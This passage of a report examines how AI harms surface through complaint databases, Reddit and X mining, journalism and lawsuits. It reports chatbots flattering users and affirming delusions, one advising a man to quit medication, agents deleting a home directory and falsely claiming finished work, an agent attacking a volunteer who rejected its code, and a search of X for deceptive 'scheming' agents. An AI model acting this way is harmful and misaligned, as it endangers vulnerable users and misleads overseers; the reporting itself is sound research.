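The FTC puts complaints in a database called Consumer Sentinel, which it shares with law enforcement agencies. It does not respond to individual complaints, but uses them to decide where to investigate and to warn consumers about fraud. A spokesperson would not say whether the agency was using complaints to investigate any AI company. The user in Virginia asked for a full investigation of their conversation logs, but OpenAI holds those logs and the complaint went to the FTC. Neither organisation could properly assess the case without information from the other.

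### Why the number of complaints is a poor guide to severity

People are much more likely to report some problems than others. A customer can see a double charge on a bank statement, knows which company made it and wants the money back. Someone who is slowly becoming dependent on a chatbot may not recognise the harm, its cause or any remedy to ask for. The table compares 10,000 cases of each, using invented probabilities for the double charge and the probabilities given earlier for the slow harm.

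| Step | Double charge | Slow psychological harm |
|---|---|---|
| Notices a problem | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Blames the company or its AI | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Knows where to report it | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Files a report | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Complaints from 10,000 cases | 648 | 18 |

The company would receive 36 times as many complaints about the charges as about the psychological harm, although the two problems are equally common and the psychological harm is much worse. If it assigned staff by number of complaints, they would spend almost all their time on billing.

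The number of complaints can also rise for reasons unrelated to harm. Complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rose from 3.2 million in 2024 to 6.6 million in 2025. The agency attributes the increase to credit repair firms and social media influencers abusing its complaint system (Berry, 2026, *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*). An AI company could see a similar surge after a news story or an organised campaign to bring back an old model. A fall in complaints can also be misleading, since people may have stopped expecting an answer.

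Companies and regulators would do better to sort complaints by the severity of the alleged harm and read the worst ones first. One person could read all 93 ChatGPT complaints in a day or two. The mother in Utah contacted the FTC in March 2025, the month before OpenAI released its sycophantic update. Her single report was unverified, but it described a specific danger that OpenAI could have searched for in its own logs.

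People need the text of complaints to find harms that no one anticipated. In August 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said it would stop publishing consumers' written accounts because they might be one-sided (Berry, 2026, *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*). Complaints are one-sided, but no one could have learned from a count alone that a chatbot was advising a man in a delusional breakdown to stop taking his medication.

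## Social media as a source of early signals

Someone who would never fill in a complaint form may still post a screenshot of a chatbot's strange answer. Occasionally such a post spreads so widely that the company has to react, and the fault can be fixed within days. Researchers can also collect millions of posts and look for patterns in them, which is slower but can pick up complaints that few people read or share.

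### Posts that spread until a company reacts

In August 2023 My AI, the chatbot in Snapchat, posted a two-toned image to the app's Stories feature, and some users thought it showed their own wall or ceiling. *Whose Risks Count?* records that Snap later confirmed the cause was a software glitch and said it had fixed the problem. The coding company Replit updated its AI agent after an incident that first came to light on X (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026, *Scheming in the wild*). Public mockery also helped end OpenAI's sycophantic April 2025 update.

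A company can reverse a decision after a campaign with few visible participants. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI restored the model within days. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, found 1,482 English posts with that hashtag on X over nine days, from only 381 accounts. The protest also included petitions and posts elsewhere, so the reversal can't be attributed to those accounts alone. OpenAI (2026) attributes it to feedback from some paying users, who wanted more time to adjust and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

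Public pressure can also work against safety. The #Keep4o posts were good evidence that some people loved GPT-4o, but not that the model was good for them. GPT-4o wrote most of the replies in the donated chat logs of people with delusions.

There is little direct evidence on how virality affects which AI failures get fixed. The company acted in all the examples above, and viral complaints that companies ignored are easier to forget. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), a study of responses to AI incidents, found changes to the system's design or development in 112 incidents (10.57%). Companies initiated 109 of these changes, usually at their own discretion. Some companies may have fixed faults without announcing it, and the study did not measure how widely each incident had spread. A better test would compare how soon companies fixed similar faults that did and did not go viral.

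### What people share and what they keep to themselves

A small difference in how shareable two posts are can lead to a large difference in attention, regardless of how many people were harmed. Suppose 100 people share a funny post and 100 share a dull one. Each person who shares the funny post leads 1.2 others to share it, on average, while each person who shares the dull one leads 0.8. In the tenth round of resharing, the funny post gets 100 × 1.2¹⁰ new shares, or about 620, and the dull one gets 100 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 11.

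Funny and shocking failures spread more easily on social media because one screenshot is enough to convey them, which is rarely true of harms that develop slowly. In the invented case of Dan, any single reply praising his fasting might look like ordinary encouragement. Shame also keeps people from posting, for example if they have fallen in love with a chatbot or lost their savings by following its advice.

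The people who post are also unrepresentative. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. Shaffer Shane and colleagues warn that X attracts technology professionals and AI enthusiasts, so it probably over-represents problems with coding agents and under-represents problems in healthcare or education. Even professional programmers may be unable to post what they see because their employers require confidentiality.

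Some posts are fake. A user can edit a screenshot, or tell the chatbot what to say and then crop out the instruction. A public link to the conversation is harder to fake, though the user may still have coaxed the chatbot into its answer.

News coverage of a fault prompts more posts about it. Some people try to reproduce the fault for fun, and others recognise something that happened to them months ago. Their posts raise the count even if the fault has become no more common, so independent reports from before the first big story are more informative than later ones.

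### How researchers mined Reddit

Mining avoids some of these problems because a post with no replies counts as much as a famous one. Rowe and colleagues, at Google and the University of Edinburgh, used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite model to build a list of AI harms from Reddit posts:

1. **Choosing forums.** The model read a sample of posts from across Reddit from May and June 2026. The researchers kept the 1,000 subreddits (Reddit's topic-based forums) with the highest share of posts about AI harm.
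2. **Filtering.** They collected 5.7 million posts from these subreddits, dated January 2025 to June 2026. They left out comments and very short posts. The model kept about 575,000 posts that it judged to be about AI harm.
3. **Summarising.** The model labelled each post with details such as who was affected and how serious the author thought the harm was, then wrote a short summary.
4. **Extracting concepts.** It turned the summaries into about 1.6 million short phrases, such as "API token leaks" and "sycophancy and excessive agreement".
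5. **Merging.** It combined similar phrases in batches of 200, over several rounds, until about 43,000 remained.
6. **Building the list.** It organised the 20,000 most common phrases into 12 categories and 47 subcategories.
7. **Sorting the posts.** It read the posts again and assigned each to one or more categories.

The model fees came to about $3,515, so a company or regulator could afford to repeat the exercise often.

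The sixth step is a weakness in a search for unanticipated harms. If only a few people had written about chatbots that praise fasting, a phrase describing this might not have made the top 20,000, and the harm would not have influenced the list.

Like complaint counts, post counts are a poor guide to severity. About 45% of the posts received a label for user frustration, 16% for false or inaccurate output and 14% for psychological distress. The subcategory for minor annoyances contains 99,458 posts, while the one for severe mental health crises and self-harm contains 5,393.

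The researchers compared their Reddit list with the 24 entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository. The Reddit list fully covers 13 entries, partly covers 8 and misses 3: the concentration of power, environmental harm, and the welfare and rights of AI systems. Over 70% of the posts describe harm to the person posting, and one person can seldom trace a harm such as the concentration of power to a particular product. The Reddit list also includes some harms missing from the MIT list, such as unfair pay algorithms for gig workers. But the comparison covers only the lists' contents, so it doesn't show whether Reddit users noticed any of the 13 shared risks before experts did.

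### How many posts the filter missed

To check the second step, the researchers reviewed 50 posts that the model had kept and 50 that it had rejected. The scores they report imply these counts:

| | About AI harm | Not about AI harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model kept | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Model rejected | 1 | 49 | 50 |

Precision is 35 out of 50, or 0.70. Recall appears to be 35 out of 36, or 0.97, but this is misleading because the model actually rejected about nine posts for every one it kept. Weighting each half of the sample by the number of posts it represents, as in stratified sampling, gives a better estimate:

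- Of the 574,760 posts the model kept, 70% were right, which makes about 402,000.
- Of the 5,179,745 it rejected, 1 in 50 was wrong, which makes about 104,000.
- Recall is therefore 402,000 / (402,000 + 104,000), or about 0.80.

Even this figure is very uncertain because it depends on a single missed post. One error in 50 is compatible with a true error rate from about 0.05% to 10.6%, which would put recall anywhere from 0.99 down to 0.42.

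With a precision of 0.70, about 172,000 of the 575,000 posts were probably not about AI harm. Rowe and colleagues relied on the later sorting to remove these, but only about 21,600 posts were placed under "Other". Most of the irrelevant posts may therefore still be in the named categories.

Missing a fifth of the posts at random would barely change a list based on hundreds of thousands of them. The missed posts would matter more if they tended to describe unfamiliar harms. The researchers told the model to exclude posts that didn't explicitly mention an AI tool. If Dan's sister had posted to ask why he had fainted, but hadn't yet read his chats, she wouldn't have known to mention AI and the model would have rejected her post.

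### Three patterns over 18 months

Posts about the privacy and security of AI agents rose steeply in early 2026, as people began using agents such as OpenClaw. One agent deleted a user's entire home directory while the user was away. Another ran into an error while installing software and tried to fix it by running a command from the error message, but the command was malicious and gave a hacker access to the computer. Other agents reported that they had finished work they had never done, which users have no reason to complain about if they believe the report.

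Complaints about exaggerated claims for AI grew more steadily. Many came from employees whose managers had ordered them to use AI tools without understanding the tools' limits. They then had to correct the output, often with no support. An AI company would struggle to detect this harm in its own logs, because the logs look much the same whether the user is an exhausted employee fixing a bad report or a satisfied customer editing a good one.

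Posts about grief over AI companions spiked most in August 2025 and February 2026, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. Smaller spikes came after Character.AI, an app for chatting with AI characters, restricted users under 18 and after it later phased out older models.

The way the researchers chose subreddits may exaggerate the growth in posts. They picked forums that had many posts about AI harm in May and June 2026, so they would have missed forums where such posts were common in early 2025 but had since declined. They also note that product changes affected the posts within days, but they ran the analysis in August 2026, when they already knew about the changes. Someone watching in real time without that knowledge would have had to decide whether a sudden rise meant anything.

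### Searching X for deceptive AI agents

Shaffer Shane and colleagues, at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, searched X for reports of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues a goal its users or developers don't want, and of related behaviour such as ignoring instructions. They collected 3.39 million posts that mentioned AI, used words suggesting deception or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat. They used a cheap model to narrow these to 183,420, and a stronger one to score the evidence in each from 0 to 9. Merging duplicates among the 895 posts that scored at least 5 left 698 incidents from October 2025 to March 2026.

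In the most serious case, an agent submitted code to a widely used programming library, and when a volunteer rejected it, the agent published a blog post attacking him. But 516 of the 698 incidents scored only 5, and many of these could be ordinary mistakes, such as an agent deleting a database because it misunderstood its instructions.

Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase, while posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold. More scheming could explain the difference, but so could wider use of agents or better evidence in people's posts.

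The search also turned up behaviour the researchers had not been looking for. In some screenshots, a model mistook a real conversation for a test in its written reasoning and adjusted its answer accordingly. Safety researchers usually worry about the reverse, that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. The posts suggest that this mistake is also worth studying, though screenshots alone can't establish how common it is.

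### Grief over withdrawn companions

Social media provides better evidence about grief over AI companions than about most slow harms, because a company usually changes the product for many users at once. Researchers can then compare posts from before and after. In February 2023 the companion app Replika abruptly removed erotic role play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about children. Some adult users experienced this as rejection by a partner. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, describes a study of 54,861 Reddit posts from around the time of this change and of the switch to GPT-5:

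| | Replika, February 2023 | ChatGPT, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts in the 30 days before | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts in the 30 days after | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about loss that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

The timing makes it likely that the updates caused the shift, although upset users may also have posted more often than contented ones. Using the word "depressed" in a post doesn't establish that a user was clinically depressed, and the study can't show how the average user felt.

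These reactions seem to go beyond annoyance at a worse product. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a survey in which Replika users predicted how they would feel about losing various things. They expected losing their companion to disappoint them about as much as losing a favourite app or brand. But they expected to mourn it more than any other technology, with only the loss of a beloved pet ranking higher.

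The MIT list has no entry for this grief, but people had warned of it. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists "vulnerability to product sunsetting", the harm that can follow when a company discontinues a product. The reaction to Replika's change had been public for two and a half years when OpenAI first removed GPT-4o.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on February 13, 2026, saying only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Out of 800 million users, that would be 800,000 people, probably including many of those most attached to the model. The company said their feedback had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It also retired GPT-5.1 on March 11, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

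Rules meant to protect users can cause the same distress. In July 2026 China restricted AI companions, partly to prevent excessive reliance on them, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent shut down companion services. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes a 24-year-old who had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years and cried for days after losing him. 冷杉RECORD's *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (2026), a Chinese report on the closures, describes a student who saw the notice on July 3, twelve days before the shutdown.

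Posts by users grieving the loss of an AI companion are more useful for deciding how a company should withdraw one than whether it should, since the grief may also be a sign of harmful dependence. Rowe and colleagues suggest advance notice, a gradual shutdown and chat histories that users can export. No major platform had deliberately designed an ending for these relationships when Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn published *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026).

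Character.AI may soon have to arrange such an ending. It still had about 12 million monthly users when it filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026, according to *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿. If the service closed for lack of a buyer, users could export their data, but the company had not promised that their characters would continue elsewhere.

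## Investigative journalism

A reporter investigating a possible AI harm can ask for the whole conversation, call the user's relatives, request medical or police records, and question the company's staff. A viral post usually shows a single screenshot, so its readers can't tell what came before it. Reporters also hear from people who would never find a complaint form, and they can compare cases involving rival chatbots, whereas each company sees only its own logs.

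### How cases reached The New York Times

Kashmir Hill, a technology reporter at The New York Times, found the problem through emails she began getting in March 2025 from people who believed they had made a great discovery with ChatGPT. One believed that technology billionaires were building bunkers because AI would end the world, and had a plan to save it. In a podcast interview, The Verge's *How chatbots — and their makers — are enabling AI psychosis* (2025), Hill said she had received strange emails for decades, but never any from people whom a chatbot had told to contact her.

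Hill wrote back and interviewed the senders. Their delusions differed, but their conversations followed a similar course. ChatGPT told the user that they had found something amazing. When the user asked what to do about it, the chatbot advised them to tell the world through reporters and listed names, including Hill's. It described her as "empathetic" and "grounded", according to The Decoder's *NYT reporter says ChatGPT is steering users who are losing touch*.

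The press was thus getting evidence of ChatGPT's fault through ChatGPT itself, but only for some kinds of harm. People who are thinking about suicide usually don't want publicity, unlike people who think they have made a discovery. The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, did not know that he had been confiding in ChatGPT for hours a day. After Adam died by suicide in April 2025, his father searched his phone for an explanation and found the conversations.

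Hill's first article on the delusions appeared in June 2025. Its main subject was Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan who had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice before asking it in May whether reality might be a computer simulation. In an extract published by Longreads, the chatbot tells him that the world "was built to contain you". After he told it which drugs he took, it advised him to stop his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medicine, take more ketamine and have "minimal interaction" with people. He followed this advice. Torres and his mother told Hill that he had no history of mental illness that might explain a break with reality. According to The Star's *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025), other people in the article included a sleepless mother with an eight-week-old baby and a federal employee whose job was at risk.

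In August, Hill wrote about Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Toronto who came to believe he was a mathematical genius after about 300 hours of conversation with ChatGPT over 21 days. Brooks had not finished high school and doubted his own discovery. He repeatedly tried to check his beliefs by asking ChatGPT whether he was crazy or deluded, and it failed him each time by assuring him that he wasn't. This pattern was visible only in the long transcript.

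For the November 2025 investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, including executives, safety engineers and researchers. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs. By then, the Times had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalised and three died.

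OpenAI had already published an account of the sycophantic April update and estimates of how many users showed signs of a mental health emergency. The investigation also described the cases of named people and reported staff accounts of the product decisions behind the chatbot's behaviour.

It is hard to say how much effect the articles had. Between June and November OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5, prompted users to take breaks in long sessions, started searching conversations for signs of suicide and self-harm, and offered parents alerts. Hayden Field, who interviewed Hill for The Verge, thinks the article about Adam Raine pushed OpenAI to rush out parental controls, but Raine's parents sued the company in the same month, which may also have played a part. Stanford psychiatrists, working with the children's media group Common Sense Media, tested GPT-5 and found it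 better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation.

### A reporter's own test

Some reporters have looked for faults by using a chatbot themselves. When Microsoft added OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023, Times columnist Kevin Roose had a long conversation with the chatbot, which told him that it loved him. Other early users received threatening messages. Roose's column brought the problem to a much wider audience, and Microsoft soon capped each conversation at five turns. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the episode also led people at OpenAI to discuss how such models might manipulate people.

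A reporter who tests a chatbot personally has the full transcript and knows nobody has edited it. But Roose was exploring what the chatbot would do under pressure, much as a red team does. His test showed that long conversations could go badly wrong, but it did not measure how often they did for people who were only searching the web.

### Meta's leaked rules

In August 2025, Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document, more than 200 pages long, that set out what the company's chatbots could say on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carries the Reuters story, says the rules allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

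Others had already reported the behaviour. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers, and Fast Company that some of the sexually suggestive ones resembled children. ParentsTogether Action, a children's rights group, had issued a warning four months earlier, according to Common Dreams. But anyone who saw such a chat could have thought the chatbot was malfunctioning, for example by ignoring its instructions. The document showed that Meta's written standards permitted the behaviour, which chat logs alone could not have proved.

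After questions from Reuters, Meta confirmed that the document was real and removed the passages about flirting and romantic role play with children. Spokesman Andy Stone said those passages were erroneous and contradicted company policy, and he admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. He said Meta had not revised other passages Reuters had flagged. The company declined to release the new version, so outsiders could not check what had changed.

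Rules also don't show what a chatbot does in practice. Reuters won a Pulitzer Prize in May 2026 for a series that combined internal documents with tests on Facebook and Instagram accounts, Ax reports. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) has since reported, based on leaked internal documents, that people reviewing ChatGPT prompts see sensitive personal information.

### Tips that linked ChatGPT and Gemini

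Online Journalism Awards' *The Dangerous Consequences of Chatbot Delusions* describes how Wall Street Journal reporters produced their shortlisted work. In July 2025, Julie Jargon profiled Jacob Irwin, an autistic man who was treated in hospital for psychosis after ChatGPT led him to believe he had made a scientific breakthrough. Her colleague Sam Schechner then heard that many ChatGPT conversations were publicly visible online, and data reporter Sam Kessler helped collect them. They found chatbots reinforcing similar beliefs in different users about religious awakenings, otherworldly origins and scientific discoveries.

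A tip from a resident of Greenwich, Connecticut, led Jargon to Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had killed his mother and himself. She and Kessler found dozens of hours of material he had posted about his conversations with ChatGPT. Her coverage led to a tip about Jonathan Gavalas, who had fallen in love with a character played by Google's Gemini and died by suicide. Neither OpenAI nor Google could have found both cases in its own logs.

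The similarities between public logs are not enough to support the description of a risk in ChatGPT's "basic programming". People who make their conversations public are not typical users, and it is impossible to tell from the logs alone how much of the behavior comes from the model's tendencies and how much from what these users asked of it.

### Two investigations from 2026

The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) first reported that OpenAI had banned the suspect's account eight months before the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. About a dozen employees had debated what to do about her messages, and some urged the company's leaders to alert the police, according to a summary in The Standard. Someone reading the chat logs would have seen her messages but not the staff's debate about them.

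OpenAI's looser criteria for referring accounts to the police can't be credited entirely to the article. Political pressure probably mattered too, and the company says it had begun refining the criteria months earlier.

In May 2026 the BBC published interviews with 14 people in six countries who had experienced delusions while using AI. Many earlier stories had concerned ChatGPT, but the BBC's cases included users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. One of them, Adam Hourican, became convinced that people were coming to kill him. PC Gamer quotes him as saying "I could have hurt somebody" and reports that xAI made no comment. Musk had called AI delusions a "major problem" with ChatGPT, a competitor's product, but had not addressed them in Grok.

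### What the case counts leave out

Published totals vary widely. In October 2025, Fortune (2025) cited an estimate of at least 17 reported cases of delusional spirals, at least three of them involving ChatGPT. A month later, the Times alone had counted nearly 50 crises involving ChatGPT. By May 2026, the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by AI, had gathered 414 cases from 31 countries, according to Hiru News. Because different people compiled these totals in different ways, the increase doesn't show that the problem grew.

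These investigations also lack a useful denominator, so, like complaint counts, they can't give a rate of harm. The share of severe cases is unreliable too. Nine hospital stays among roughly 50 people is about 18%, but a family is more likely to contact a reporter after a hospital stay than after a milder episode, and an editor is more likely to print the story.

More than 100 therapists and psychiatrists later told the Times about both helpful and harmful chatbot use among their patients, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026). One forensic psychiatrist in California described two such cases among about 30 people she had evaluated in the previous year. That figure has a denominator, but people who need a forensic evaluation are very different from ordinary chatbot users.

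The same people also appear in several outlets. Brooks's story has run in the Times, in Fortune and in an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026). Some of the BBC's interviewees belong to the Human Line Project, and the news agency AFP found people through what appears to be the same group for eNCA's *'I applied to be pope'*. Moore and colleagues got some of their chat logs from the Human Line Project and others from people referred by journalists. A newspaper and an academic study that describe the same pattern may therefore be describing some of the same people.

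Most of the people named in these stories live in English-speaking countries. The BBC's account of a neurologist in Japan is an exception, and the support group's list suggests there are many more cases abroad. English-language newspapers tend to hear from their own readers, so their coverage is weak evidence of where the harm is most common.

News values also favour some harms over others. Hill told The Verge that she was almost more afraid of ordinary uses than of breakdowns. Chatbots have persuaded some of the people who write to her that a small consumer problem, such as a wrong charge, is a scandal for an investigative reporter. A story about a disputed bill seldom makes the front page, even though these people seem to be handing over their judgement a little at a time, which is close to what Anthropic's disempowerment study tried to measure.

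### Disagreement about cause

The order of events in a transcript can suggest a cause without proving it. Torres's delusional week came after his conversation about simulations, but he was also taking ketamine, which can make people feel detached from reality, and he stopped two medicines. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *What is ‘AI psychosis’ and how can ChatGPT affect your mental health?*, San Francisco psychiatrist Keith Sakata lists drug use and sleep deprivation among the possible triggers of psychosis. ChatGPT may have fed the delusion directly, worsened it through the advice about drugs, or both. The advice was dangerous whatever started the delusion, and the transcript is good evidence that the chatbot gave it.

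Hill was surprised that many of the people she interviewed seemed stable and had no known history of mental illness. This is weaker evidence that the chatbot caused their illness than it sounds, because everyone who develops a psychotic illness has a first episode, and some would have had it without a chatbot. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 61% of the cases at one large medical centre involved patients in their first episode. These patients may be especially vulnerable to a chatbot that agrees with them, so the chatbot could still have contributed even if the illness was already developing.

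Clinicians who spoke to the Washington Post for the Philadelphia Inquirer article were cautious. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association said there were "just a lot of anecdotal stories" and too little evidence to explain them. Kevin Caridad, a psychotherapist who has advised AI developers, thought that chatbots probably don't create new conditions but can trigger illness in a predisposed person. He said "one or two or five cases" could not establish a direct link. Both wanted the reports taken seriously but objected to drawing conclusions about cause or frequency from them.

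Predisposition may be common, though. Sam Altman wrote that serious problems could arise for "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this may understate the risk, since studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. Most will never have a crisis over a chatbot, but the group is too large for a company to treat as a rare exception when designing a product.

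### How coverage can change later reports

News stories give people a name for what happened to them. The Pulitzer Center describes a man called Jim who spent weeks wondering whether his psychotic episode came from his own troubled history. Then Etienne Brisson, the founder of the Human Line Project, told him about hundreds of similar cases and the term "AI psychosis". Jim came to see his episode as one of them, and his mental health worker agreed. Anyone who interviewed him afterwards would hear this new explanation. It may be right, or the label may have led him to give his history too little weight.

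The emails that Hill received in March 2025 are valuable because they arrived before she had published anything about these delusions, so her articles can't have taught the senders what to say. Dated chat logs also help guard against the influence of press coverage, because a user who later reinterprets a conversation can't easily change what it contains.

Chatbots have also continued to send people to journalists. *ChatGPT Keeps Telling People 404 Media Can Solve Their Tech Support Problems* (Koebler, October 2026) reported that the technology site was receiving large numbers of AI-written requests for help with other companies' products. A newsroom that counted such emails as a sign of harm would now mostly be measuring how often ChatGPT recommends reporters, and the few emails from people in danger would be harder to spot.

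### What companies could check

Companies tend to describe the published cases as rare, and reporters can't prove otherwise without the companies' data. The publishers also have interests in how OpenAI is covered. The Times is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and the Washington Post has a content partnership with the company, which its article disclosed. These ties are a good reason to prefer stories that quote transcripts and name their sources, but don't make the reporting wrong.

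Hill has suggested a search that only a company could run, for people who used a chatbot eight hours a day for three weeks and then stopped. Some of them will have finished a project, gone on holiday or switched to a competitor. Others may have been in hospital. The company would have to contact them or their families to find out which.

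## Lawsuits and government investigations

A court can order a company to hand over records that a reporter could only ask for. A US civil case begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff (the person suing) sets out what allegedly happened and which laws the defendant allegedly broke. The court has not yet ruled on these claims, and they usually aren't sworn, although a lawyer who signs a complaint with no factual basis risks a penalty. If the defendant's early attempts to end the case fail, the two sides go through discovery, in which each can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. Many cases end in a settlement, an agreement to drop the suit, usually in return for money and often without an admission of fault.

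Families often already have the chat history on a relative's phone. Discovery in a lawsuit can add the company's own records, such as safety flags, test results and staff messages. It can also reach other people's conversations. The New York Times, for example, obtained an order for 20 million chats in its copyright case. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that the judge told OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs by April 17, eight days after she sued.

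Few cases move that fast. The table shows where the main injury suits stood in early December 2026.

| Case | Filed | Who suffered harm, according to the plaintiffs | State of the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | October 2024 | A 14-year-old who died by suicide | Settlement agreed in January 2026, terms unpublished |
| Raine v. OpenAI | August 2025 | A 16-year-old who died by suicide | In a joint proceeding in San Francisco |
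| Seven suits against OpenAI | November 2025 | Four people who died by suicide and three who survived delusions | In the same proceeding |
| Lyons v. OpenAI | December 2025 | Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself | In federal court, after a judge refused to pause it |
| Habib, Hill and Works v. OpenAI | October 2026 | A 15-year-old who died by suicide and two people who survived psychosis | Habib in the San Francisco proceeding, with the others expected to join |

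### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI in federal court in Florida. Her son, Sewell Setzer, had died in February 2024 after months of chats with a character from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia alleged that the app had drawn him into an emotional and sexual relationship. She also sued Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired its founders.

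In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She was not prepared to treat chatbot output as speech at that stage, which left open whether the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), however, describes her as rejecting the First Amendment argument. The ruling gave other families a reason to sue, but it did not establish that the chatbot caused Sewell's death, because a judge at that stage assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true.

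Other families also sued, including three in September 2025. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several of these families in January 2026, before any jury heard the evidence. The complaints showed the public what some teenagers' conversations looked like, but a trial might also have revealed how many similar conversations Character Technologies knew about.

### Raine v. OpenAI

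Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in August 2025 over the death of their son Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from telling his parents. They also alleged that OpenAI's moderation software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, which would mean the software detected the danger long before his family did.

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a post that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training could "degrade" as a conversation grew longer. This may be the most useful disclosure to follow any of the suits, because it described a general fault that outsiders could test for. OpenAI disclosed this voluntarily, so it shows the effect of public and legal pressure rather than of legal discovery.

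OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam's death. It argues that he broke its terms of use by getting around ChatGPT's safety features, and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times in nine months, according to the news digest *OpenAI launches shopping assistant alongside Google AI Overview issues*. Even if accurate, that count would not refute the family's main allegation, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line in one message and give dangerous help in the next. OpenAI also said that the Raines had quoted the chats selectively. It filed the transcripts with the court under seal, which protects Adam's privacy but prevents the public from checking either side's account.

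Legal discovery can also be hard on families. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had asked the Raines for a list of everyone who attended Adam's memorial. Some families may not sue if they expect such requests, and the public may then never hear of their cases.

### The San Francisco cases

On November 6, 2025, two legal groups filed seven more suits against OpenAI, and Tech Justice Law Project's *Seven “AI Delusional Disorder” Cases* (2025) lists them. Four of the people in these cases died, at ages 17, 23, 26 and 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The survivors include Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, whose stories newspapers had already reported, so the suits and the press coverage are partly the same evidence.

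The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative", according to a press release quoted in MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). OpenAI employees described doubts to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, but these don't confirm the claim because they concerned the April 2025 update, and GPT-4o had come out in May 2024. Legal discovery could settle the matter by producing the warnings, if they exist.

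The lawyers asked in November 2025 for one judge to handle the California cases together. The court agreed in early 2026 and paused the 12 existing cases until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Judge Ethan Schulman did not approve the plaintiffs' lead lawyers until August. According to early reports, the Raine case was expected to reach a jury in 2026. By December the proceeding had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), and the parties were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service.

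Whether ChatGPT is a product or a service matters because the maker of a defective product can be liable without having been careless. The families say that OpenAI's design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety, are product defects. If ChatGPT is a service, as OpenAI argues, they would have to rely on other claims, such as negligence, which requires showing that the company failed to take reasonable care. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a legal guide, describes courts avoiding the general question by asking whether a particular feature works like an ordinary product component or safety mechanism. This approach encourages plaintiffs to name a specific feature, which safety researchers can then test.

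Soelberg's estate sued separately in federal court. OpenAI wanted that case paused until the end of a state case about the killing of his mother, Suzanne Adams. Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause it in April 2026 because he doubted that the state case would resolve everything, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Adams's estate had complained that OpenAI would not give it Soelberg's full chat history. Only the company could supply the conversations he had not posted online.

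### New kinds of harm in the suits of 2026

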